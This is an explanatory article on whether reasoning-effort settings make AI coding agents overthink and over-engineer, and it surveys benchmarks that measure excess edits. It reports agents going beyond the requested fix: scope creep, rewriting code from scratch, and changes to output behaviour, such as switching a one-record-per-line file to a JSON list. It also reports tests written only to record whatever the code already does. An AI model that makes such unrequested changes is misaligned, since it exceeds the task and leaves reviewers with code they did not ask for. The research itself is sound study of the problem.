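# Overthinking in reasoning models: does extra reasoning effort over-engineer code for routine tasks?

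## What are overthinking and over-engineering, and what does an effort setting change?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Most now have an effort setting, usually with levels like low, medium, high and max, that sets how much work the model should do on a request. A recurring complaint from developers is that these models do more than the task requires when writing or editing code. For example, a developer who asks for a small bug fix might also get a new helper class, a configuration option, a batch of tests and a cleaned-up version of a nearby function.

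*Overthinking* is extra reasoning or checking that does not improve the result and sometimes makes it worse. *Over-engineering* is adding abstractions, options, checks, tests or files that the task does not need. Overthinking happens while the model works, whereas over-engineering is found in the code it produces, so the two do not necessarily increase together. Many developers reasonably suspect that overthinking leads to over-engineering and that a high effort level leads to both.

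### Models, agents and patches

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a trace, which is intermediate work where it may try an approach, make a mistake and go back. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns readers not to take the word "reasoning" literally, because it describes a kind of output and doesn't imply that the model reasons as a person does.

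The habit comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding exercises with unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as expected). A correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, it rewarded only the final answer and its format, not the reasoning trace, but the model began to backtrack and correct itself anyway. Under a simple 0-or-1 reward, a correct answer scores the same whether it takes forty tokens or four thousand.

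A coding agent puts such a model in a loop. At each step the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as new text. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to add a like button. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that should work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's own coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together in practice.

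The harness is the software around the model. According to *Components of A Coding Agent*, it manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. It supplies the standing instructions, selects which files and earlier messages the model receives, and determines when to call the model again. The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, or in one product before and after an update. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A developer who sees an agent behave differently after such a change cannot easily tell whether the model, the effort level or the instructions caused it.

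The loop produces a patch, the set of changes that an agent or a developer makes to a codebase. Researchers usually grade patches by running tests. The benchmark that comes up most often is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from Python projects. The grader applies the model's patch, runs the repository's tests, and counts the issue as resolved if they pass. A model's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves. Each issue also has a reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers made. Some other datasets use a known minimal fix instead. Comparing a model's patch with the reference patch gives some idea of how much extra the model added. The tests don't measure this, so a 3-line patch and a 300-line patch score the same if both pass.

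### What the effort setting changes

Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the effort setting on Claude models, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At the low level, the model still does some thinking on a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate parameter sets a hard token limit and cuts the response off there, even if it is unfinished.

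Hallie (2026), a member of the team that builds Claude Code, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the chosen effort level is sent to the model with the user's request. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are the same at every level. The model learned during training how to behave at each level, so the level acts as another input, much like the wording of the request.

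Claude's effort setting applies to everything the model outputs: its reasoning, its tool calls and the text it addresses to the user. In a coding agent, the setting also influences how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues through a multi-step task before reporting back. Hallie writes that at low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it. In one of Hallie's illustrations, the high-effort run of a prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens as the low-effort run.

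Developers and vendors disagree about whether high effort makes models overdo easy tasks. Hallie says that Claude becomes more disposed to double-check at higher effort levels but generally won't pad out a simple task, and that Anthropic watches for overthinking in training because it makes the model less effective. This is useful as a statement of the company's aims, but it includes no figures, and the complaints are about the exceptions that "generally" allows for.

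The setting also does different things on different models, so reporting the effort level without the model's name is incomplete. Anthropic's general description says effort affects text replies, but the company notes that effort barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2 and that a lower level does not reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5. The same level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and Anthropic tells customers to test the levels again when they move to a new model. The default level also varies between models.

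Other companies pass the effort level to the model in much the same way. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, takes a number. According to the company's *Thinking effort*, the accompanying software accepts any value from 0 up to but not including 1 and writes it into a system message. If the developer doesn't set a value, the software uses 0.9, which counts as high.

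### How a model learns its levels

Adding "Reasoning effort: low" to the prompt of an arbitrary model would not have the same effect, because a model has to be trained to respond to those words. Raschka describes two common ways to do this training.

One way is to fine-tune the model on prompts that carry an effort label, each paired with a response that shows the desired amount of reasoning. NVIDIA introduced the medium-effort mode of its Nemotron 3 Ultra this way, using examples that a gpt-oss model had generated at its own medium level.

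The other route changes the reward. Inkling is the clearest case. For each training attempt, Thinking Machines put the desired effort level in the system message and adjusted what each generated token cost. The company has not published the formula, but Raschka's conceptual account amounts to something like

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(e)\,T$$

where R_task is the score for the task, T is the number of tokens, e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the price per token, which is high when the requested effort is low. Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose a further round of checking takes 500 tokens and raises the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, worth 0.1 in expected reward. At a price of 0.001 per token the check costs 0.5, and training pushes the model to skip it. At 0.0001 it costs 0.05, and training pushes the model to do it. Now take a task so easy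 that the first answer is almost certainly right. The check gains next to nothing, so any positive price argues for stopping. On this arithmetic a high effort level need not produce overthinking on routine work, provided that the price is above zero and that training included enough easy tasks for the model to learn when to stop. If the price at the top level is zero, nothing in the formula argues for stopping at all.

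Real training recipes are more complicated. DeepSeek V4 has one mode without reasoning and two with it, Think High and the stronger Think Max. DeepSeek trained Think Max with a longer context window and a smaller length penalty than Think High, and added a system instruction to use maximum effort. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks that a program could mark, a correct response within the budget earned 1, an incorrect one earned 0, and any response over the budget earned −1, even if it was correct. Moonshot first trained a max-effort version with a generous budget, then tightened the budget to get high and low versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produced nine specialist models. It then distilled them into one model by training it to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

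The details are not public for the models that most developers pay for. Raschka suggests that OpenAI combined both routes for gpt-oss and GPT-5.6, but calls this an educated guess. Hallie confirms that Anthropic trained Claude to respond to effort levels, but doesn't say how. Academic groups have published their own methods. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) released an open recipe called ThinkDial with high, medium and low modes. The medium mode halves the number of tokens and reduces performance by less than 10%. *E1*, another reinforcement-learning method, treats effort as relative, on the grounds that users can't set an absolute number of tokens without knowing beforehand how hard the problem is. After training with E1, a model at maximal effort still adapts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

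The explicit penalties here all apply to length. Code is made of tokens too, so a per-token penalty discourages bloated patches to some extent, but it penalizes a thousand tokens of reasoning and a thousand tokens of needless classes equally.

### Three kinds of excess

A developer who says a model "overthinks" may mean that it reasons too long, checks too much, or writes too much code.

In most of the research literature, overthinking means excess reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to generate reasoning that is needlessly long, redundant or complex, which slows the response, raises its cost and can lower its accuracy. A model can overthink in this sense and still produce a perfect patch.

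An agent that checks too much opens files that have no bearing on the change, reruns tests that have already passed, or pursues a second theory of a bug after confirming the first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start of a task than earlier models did, especially at higher effort settings, and may gather extensive context or follow several lines of research that nobody asked for. The guide adds that this early work often improves the result. It also lists "task scope and over-verification" among the ways the later Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models.

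Unlike excess reasoning or redundant test runs, excess code remains after the session ends, and somebody has to review an unneeded class and maintain it for years. The most concrete description of the problem is Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, which an unofficial prompt library reproduces as guidance for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the prompt, a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up, a simple feature doesn't need extra configurability, and errors that can't occur don't need handling. Anthropic probably wrote these instructions because its model had been doing these things.

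*Over-editing* is changing more of the existing code than the task requires, such as rewriting a working function to alter one line of it. *Unneeded code* here means only code in a patch that could be removed without making the patch fail the check used to judge the task. This definition makes unneeded code measurable, but the result depends on the check. A guard against malformed input counts as unneeded if no test supplies malformed input, even if a careful engineer would keep it. Sometimes the behaviour a user reports is already correct, and the code should not change. Leaving it unchanged is *abstention*, and a tendency to edit it anyway is *action bias*.

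One of these excesses can occur without the others. An agent can deliberate for ten minutes and then change a single character, and a model with no reasoning trace can write an elaborate class hierarchy on its first attempt. Vendors describe milder examples. Anthropic says the effort level on Opus 5 controls how much the model thinks but doesn't reliably change the length of its reply. Hallie observes that on routine work at the same effort level, a larger Claude model uses more tokens than a smaller one because it takes extra verification steps, although both generally get the task right. Neither observation covers patch size, which has to be measured separately.

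Academic taxonomies don't fill that gap. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts overthinking by where it occurs in a loop of proposing, developing and verifying an approach. A model may generate many candidate plans without pursuing any of them far enough, work through a trivial problem at great length, or keep verifying without recognizing that it already has the answer. These are all failures to stop, and none describes the code the model produces.

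### Long answers to short questions

The idea that reasoning models overthink began with arithmetic. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models the question in the title. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gave thirteen solutions in a single 901-token response. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. The other twelve included an analogy with counting objects, a check by subtraction, and conversions into binary and Roman numerals.

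To put a number on the waste, Chen and colleagues defined an outcome efficiency over N problems:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in C}\frac{f_k}{L_k}$$

Here C is the set of problems for which the response contains a correct answer, L_k is the length in tokens of the whole response to problem k, and f_k is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. A problem that the model never gets right adds nothing to the sum. For 2 + 3 the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42% and 52% on this measure across three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct answer, the first attempt was correct more than 92% of the time. Both models also repeated the solution more often on easier problems, although they used fewer tokens on them overall. QwQ averaged 3.7 rounds of solution on the two easiest levels of a competition set and 3.0 on the two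 hardest.

This measure counts every check that confirms a correct result as waste, which is harsh because the model has no answer key while it works. The long traces also came with a large gain in accuracy on hard problems. On the competition set, DeepSeek-R1 got 96.4% right, against 75.4% for the conventional Llama-3.3-70B. On primary-school word problems, which are more like a routine coding request, DeepSeek-R1 got 97.1% right against Llama's 95.6%, using about five times as many tokens.

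*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, found a similar pattern using puzzles, which allow finer control over difficulty. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its conventional sibling V3, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. On the easiest versions, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. With thinking on, a model often reached the correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. At medium difficulty the thinking models did clearly better, and at high difficulty every model failed. The abstract says that standard models outperformed reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the results section's more cautious wording, "comparable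 to, or even better than", is the safer summary.

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on fourteen elementary operations, such as sorting a list or finding a mean. They report that reasoning models generate about 18 times more tokens while sometimes scoring lower. That multiple matches one pair of Microsoft models. Phi-4 answered 78.9% of questions correctly with an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 69.5% correctly with 6,781. But in a smaller, weaker pair, the reasoning version scored higher than Phi-4-mini, 70.2% to 54.6%, using about eleven times the tokens. These mixed results don't establish a general rule about how longer reasoning affects accuracy.

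The same study separately tested effort settings, which bears more directly on the question. On OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, accuracy was already at its best at low effort and stayed flat at medium and high, while token use rose. Accuracy for o3 was 97% at every level, with roughly 8% more tokens at the higher ones. That left only three points to gain, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from more effort, but routine work also leaves little room for improvement.

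Every model in these experiments has been superseded. By July 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's documentation now centres on models two major versions beyond Claude 3.7. The multiples of twenty and eighteen come from QwQ, R1 and Phi-4, and there is no reason to expect them from a current model, particularly one whose developer penalised length in training.

### Reasoning in place of acting

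*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) brought the word into software engineering with a different meaning. The study ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, a harness that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. It defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning when the model ought to be seeking feedback from its environment. When debugging, an agent that overthinks in this sense imagines what a test would show and reasons from there, instead of running the test to check its guess.

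They looked for three patterns. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent plans at length and does little; in their example, a request to add a command-line option leads to some twenty steps of planning and no edit. In *rogue actions*, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In *premature disengagement*, it gives up or declares the job done based on its own prediction. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each trajectory (the log of everything an agent did on a task) and scored it from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had succeeded. Four human experts also scored 20 trajectories, and their ranking of models correlated with the automated one at 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison appears to cover only four models, in which case a rank correlation of 0.8 means one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order.

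Models with higher average overthinking scores resolved fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a resolve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among conventional models. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for conventional models. The analysis covered 4,018 trajectories according to the abstract, but 3,908 according to the results section.

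The correlation is strong, but it does not show that overthinking caused the failures, since weak models may simply be prone to both. Cuadron and colleagues partly concede this when they explain why smaller models had higher overthinking scores. They suggest that these models fail repeatedly in the environment and then fall back on their own reasoning, which would mean that failure comes before overthinking.

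Contrary to the popular story, OpenAI's o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score at high effort than at low effort in the paper's experiment, 2.43 against 2.77. The difference is small compared with the spread between individual runs, and the paper's text overstates it as 35% when the published averages imply 14%. o1 also resolved more issues at high effort, 29.1% against 21.0%, but the runs cost $1,400 instead of $400. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score resolved 27.3% of issues for $800.

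Changing the interface had a larger effect than changing the effort level. The researchers kept o1 at high effort but let it use native function calling, a structured format for requesting tools that was in the model's training. Its resolve rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. They doubt that the format explains all of that gain, because it added only five points on a separate function-calling benchmark.

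The score in this paper by Cuadron and colleagues measures how much agents think when they should act, so it may not support complaints about 2026 coding agents. Developers now complain about agents that act too much, by reading one more file, running the tests again and editing functions that nobody mentioned. The scoring guide's example of a perfect 0 is a model that keeps retrying similar configurations and waits for feedback each time. An agent that turned a one-line fix into a new module could also score close to zero if it ran the tests after every edit.

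## How much unneeded code do coding agents write?

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a short Python function with an off-by-one bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted sixty, adding code to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests.

Each of 20 models received the same request five times. Among the models whose attempts all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so the bug did not require a long fix. Newer releases did not reliably write shorter patches than the models they replaced.

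### Bugs with a known smallest fix

The smallest possible fix for a bug is usually unknown, so Zhu and colleagues created their own bugs. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python exercises with reference solutions and tests, and changed each solution in one or two places. The changes came from a list of 14 kinds of small error, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or flipping `True` to `False`. They kept a changed function only if it failed its tests. Reversing the changes therefore gives a known minimal fix. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none touches more than two lines. The functions average about ten executable lines, and the longest has 34.

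This coding task is very routine, and the plain prompt was short: "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The standing instructions were to leave the function's signature, default arguments and docstring alone. The word "complete" is a weakness in the design. The prompt also described the code as what the user had written "so far", and a reader could fairly take the two together as an invitation to add things, which may explain some of the excess.

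To measure the excess, Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of the function: the corrupted one (C), the known fix (G, for "gold") and the model's output (M). The excess edit distance is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where d is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. Take this invented function body, in which the > should be >=:

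```python
total = 0
for x in values:
    if x > limit:
        total += x
return total
```

The body has 18 tokens and the fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/18, or about 0.06. Suppose a model makes that fix and also puts `if values is None: return 0` at the top. The guard adds 7 tokens, which makes 8 edits in a body that now has 25 tokens, so d(M, C) is 8/25, or 0.32. The excess is about 0.26. A score of zero means the model changed exactly as much as the known fix does. Because the functions are short, a single guard that few reviewers would mind in a large file produces a sizeable score.

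Their second measure is added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a standard score that rises with every branch and loop in the code, and faster when they are nested. Zhu and colleagues subtract the known fix's score from the model's. The guard in the example adds one `if`, so it adds 1. A repair that renames every variable would add no complexity but would have a large edit distance.

To test these measures, three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote which. For each pair, they chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that stayed closer to the original code. Among pairs where a majority chose one repair, excess edit distance matched that choice 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched it about 70% of the time for each.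 The ease-of-review result is more informative, since a patch that changes less is more faithful almost by definition. The developers were not asked whether they would have wanted the extra code.

In a separate audit, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess scores and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A high score therefore usually indicates over-editing.

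### Results under the plain prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode. With the plain prompt, these averaged an excess edit distance of 0.195 and repaired 81.5% of the functions. The table shows a selection of the results with reasoning turned off. For models that always reason, it shows the variant the researchers listed as non-reasoning.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
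|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 1.56 |

GPT-5.5's excess editing is more than four times that of Opus 4.7, which also repaired more of the functions, so passing the tests does not require large edits. Turning reasoning on raised these figures for some models and lowered them for others. All of these models have successors, which may rank differently.

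The amount of unneeded code also varies widely between repairs, which averages don't show. In a larger run, five frontier models attempted 2,000 damaged functions and produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third of those were no larger than the known fix, while 530, or 6%, had an excess of 0.5 or more, which means rewriting much of the code in functions this short.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 large repairs by what the extra code did. Each repair could have more than one label. In 64%, the model making the repair had added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. In 63%, it had rewritten the solution from scratch instead of patching it. In 35%, the repair changed what the function returned or how it affected other things, and in 24% it added features, such as extra lines and labels on a plot. GPT-5.5 had written some of these repairs itself, but four other models labelled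 a sample and mostly agreed with it. They agreed least on which repairs changed outputs.

The edits that changed a function's output are the worrying ones. One function wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line, and needed small corrections to a guard, its timing and an index. GPT-5.5 made it collect all the measurements and write them as a single JSON list. The tests passed, but any other program that expected one record per line would have broken.

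Among the bug types that the researchers single out for heavy over-editing, the models had the highest repair rate, 87.4%, on wrongly shifted slice boundaries (for example, asking for items 2 to 5 of a list instead of 1 to 5). These bugs also led to the largest excess, 0.353, in how much code the models changed.

Chai, Zhu and colleagues found similar results in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026). They also inserted bugs into working programs, then measured precision, roughly the share of a model's edits that the repair needed. No frontier model exceeded 72%, even when the prompt explicitly asked for minimal debugging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the more precise models.

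Both benchmarks use small, self-contained programs. In a real repository, a coding agent has to read more code and follow conventions, and it has more places to make an unrequested change, so the results might be better or worse.

### Longer patches in real repositories

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that coding-agent research neglects the people who use the agents. They compared agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches, using public leaderboard runs in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness. They counted only issues the model had resolved. They removed new files, test changes and everything that wasn't Python, then divided the length of the agent's patch in characters by the length of the developer's.

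For every model, more than 15% of the resolved issues had a patch over 1.5 times as long as the reference. Both that share and the average ratio of patch length to reference length were higher for more recently released models. This suggests that patches are growing, but part of the trend could come from differences in the issues themselves. Each model's figures cover only the issues it resolved, and newer models usually resolve some harder ones that older models failed.

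To find out why some patches were longer than their references, Wang and colleagues showed each longer patch to two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked them to pick one or more reasons from a fixed list.

| Reason | What it looks like | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | An explicit loop where a built-in function would do | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Reformatting code, or editing functions the developer left alone | 50–65% |
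| Overly defensive code | Error handling or checks for missing values that the developer did not write | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments explaining obvious code | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | A new class, wrapper or configuration option | About 10% |

Over-engineering in the narrow sense, meaning needless classes and options, comes last in the table by a wide margin. This is partly because the method removes new files before the comparison, including any module the agent created for the task. SWE-bench issues are also mostly bug fixes, which offer fewer opportunities for new architecture than feature requests do. Still, the table suggests that developers who complain of over-engineering may often be reacting to verbosity and edits outside the task.

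The judges had to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and to give at least one reason for every longer patch. They couldn't answer that an extra check was a good idea. The table therefore shows how longer patches differ from the developer's, but not whether those differences are bad.

A patch can also leave a codebase with too much code by failing to remove old code. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents deleted the same lines that developers had deleted when fixing SWE-bench Verified issues. They ran five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in the OpenHands harness. On the issues that all five resolved, the average patch missed 28% to 35% of the developer's deletions, although the agents nearly always edited the right file.

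In 29% of passing patches, the agent kept the logic that the developer had removed and put a condition around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern Guard-and-Go. In its most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report, and the old code still handles everything else. The next person to read the function has to work out whether both paths are necessary. A language model assigned these labels and had to cite lines from the patches to support each one.

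Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's in 61% of cases, with a median size ratio of 1.67. The share ranged from 33% for Opus 4.5 to 98% for GLM-4.6, so an Opus patch could leave obsolete code behind without being larger than the developer's. Ebrahimi and colleagues caution that size alone does not show that added code is unnecessary. They also accept that an agent may have kept a line for a good reason, since the developer's fix is only one possible fix.

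### Taking the patch apart block by block

All of these comparisons treat the developer's patch, or a planted fix, as the standard. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, make the strongest case against measuring excess by size. A long patch could be long because the agent wrote tests, because it solved the problem in another valid way, or because it padded the code, and a line count doesn't distinguish between these. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, tested directly whether each part of a patch was necessary. Their method works like this:

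1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original files, and exclude the run if the result does not match the submitted patch exactly.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is an unbroken run of changed lines in one file, and changes with only one unchanged line between them count as a single block. So does a whole new file.
3. Put one block back to the way it was before the agent touched it, and leave the rest of the patch in place.
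4. Rerun the task's tests. If a test fails, the block was needed. If everything still passes, it was unneeded.
5. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

The necessity precision of a patch is then

$$\text{NP} = \frac{\text{number of needed blocks}}{\text{number of blocks in the patch}}$$

Goel and colleagues illustrate necessity precision with an invented issue in which `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. The agent's patch has four blocks: a type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

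The main figures exclude tests and cover only blocks of code. The SWE-bench grader resets the test files before it runs, so removing a test the agent wrote cannot change the result. Counting these tests as unneeded would mostly measure how many tests a model writes.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, all running in GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages that mostly ask for new features. The researchers graded the developers' patches the same way.

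On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer outside test files. Counting only code blocks, the ratio was 0.86, so the model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. The ratio for all changes was 2.33, but that figure includes the agents' tests and leaves out the developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately from the source patch.

Of the agents' extra edits (test edits plus all unneeded blocks), 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments and formatting. Agents varied widely in how often they edited tests. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367.

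Patches for the longer DeepSWE tasks have about six times as many blocks as SWE-bench patches, and code makes up 58% of the extra edits, compared with 26% for tests. The SWE-bench breakdown is more reassuring, but it is not a reliable guide to feature work.

### How much of the code is unneeded?

On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch are unneeded. That average gives every patch equal weight, and more than half of the patches contain only one code block, which always scores as needed because removing it undoes the whole fix. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, 3,987 of about 15,190 are unneeded, or 26%. Pooling also raises the figure for developers' patches, from 14% to 33%. So 11% is a fair estimate for a typical bug fix, which is often a single edit, but about a quarter is closer for fixes that touch several places.

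Goel and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on the amount of unneeded code, since the tests miss some behaviour that matters. But the method could also undercount, because it treats a whole block as needed if any line in it is needed. If GPT-5.4 had written its sixty lines as one block, all of them would have counted as needed. For the same reason, the method misses most verbose code, which is the most common complaint in Wang and colleagues' table.

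Removing blocks one at a time can also miss needless abstractions. Suppose an agent puts its fix inside a new helper class and calls that class from the old function. Removing the class breaks the call, and removing the call undoes the fix, so both blocks count as needed even if two plain lines would have been enough. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead when blocks depend on each other or mix needed and unneeded lines. This is a serious gap for studying over-engineering, because a needless class and its caller are the kind of code such a study should catch. Weighting the blocks by their number of lines hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it doesn't separate needed from unneeded lines within a block.

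The method also misses code that the agent should have deleted. A Guard-and-Go patch leaves the old logic unchanged, so that logic doesn't appear in the patch. The tests fail without the new guard, so the patch can score a perfect 1.

### Do agents write more unneeded code than developers?

Judged by the task tests, agents were slightly better than the developers at avoiding unneeded code, with an average necessity precision for code of 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three left more. Those three were Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. On DeepSWE, the agents and developers were nearly equal, at 0.797 and 0.785.

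The developers' score looks poor because benchmark tests don't exercise everything that a developer fixes. Goel and colleagues therefore used a stricter method to recheck the code blocks that had come out as unneeded. For each block, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small scripts that call the changed code with various inputs and print the results. The researchers ran these scripts on the repository with the agent's full patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developer's patch. If removing the block changed the results, and the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed because the agent had fixed something real that the tests didn't cover.

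They could run this check on 3,559 of the agents' unneeded blocks:

- 35% matched the developer's behaviour and became needed.
- 45% changed behaviour in a way that the developer's patch did not, for instance by raising or swallowing an error on a nearby input.
- 8% gave mixed results or matched neither version.
- 11% had no effect that the scripts could detect.

The same check reclassified 84% of the developers' supposedly unneeded blocks as needed. Average necessity precision rose to 0.925 for agents and 0.970 for developers, so agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind.

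That reversal is somewhat suspect because the rule favours developers. Any block in the developer's patch that changes behaviour passes automatically, since the patch is being compared with itself, while an agent's block has to match one particular person's choices. When Goel and colleagues tried a more lenient rule, which counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour at all, the agents moved ahead again by 0.8 points. The comparison with developers thus depends on the definition of a needed block, and neither side has a convincing lead.

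The 45% figure is more useful than the contest. It represents 1,586 blocks, about one in ten of all the code blocks the agents wrote. Each one changed what the software does in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required. Reviewers have to think about these blocks, whereas they can skim a pointless comment.

### Are the extra tests any use?

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests, so it matters whether those tests are useful. Goel and colleagues checked this with mutation testing, which involves planting small artificial bugs in working code and counting how many the tests detect. They planted 1,962 bugs in code that agents had patched, across 271 issues. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own task tests.

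The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. By this measure the agents' tests are decent, and many maintainers would welcome them.

However, in about half of the patches with test edits, the agent wrote all of its surviving tests after it had finished the necessary code, and it saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in only 9%. A test written after the code can record whatever the code does, including its mistakes. Such a test will still catch planted bugs, because it fails when the code's behavior changes. In patches with unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in that code, so someone has to maintain those tests as well as the unneeded code.

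A developer who asked for a one-line change may also not want a test, however good it is, and mutation testing can't show whether they do.

### Unneeded is not the same as unwanted

Tests cover only some inputs, so a block of code may be worth keeping even if the tests pass without it. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger patches, only about half of the code blocks in the developers' own patches were needed to pass the tests. Experienced maintainers wrote and accepted those patches, so it's unlikely that the other half was all unnecessary.

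The opposite error is also possible. A maintainer may reject a needed block because it duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions, problems that no test would detect.

Goel and colleagues looked for some independent support for the unneeded label. They identified the agents' code blocks that lay outside every function the developer had touched, about 18% of the total, reasoning that a developer probably wouldn't have written them. Then they checked how well different measures picked out these blocks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unneeded label scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478. Testing whether a block is needed was therefore better at finding out-of-place edits than measuring its size, which was no better than guessing. But fewer than half of the blocks labeled unneeded lay outside those functions. The researchers have prepared 80 blocks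 for people to label as required or over-editing, but have not yet collected any labels.

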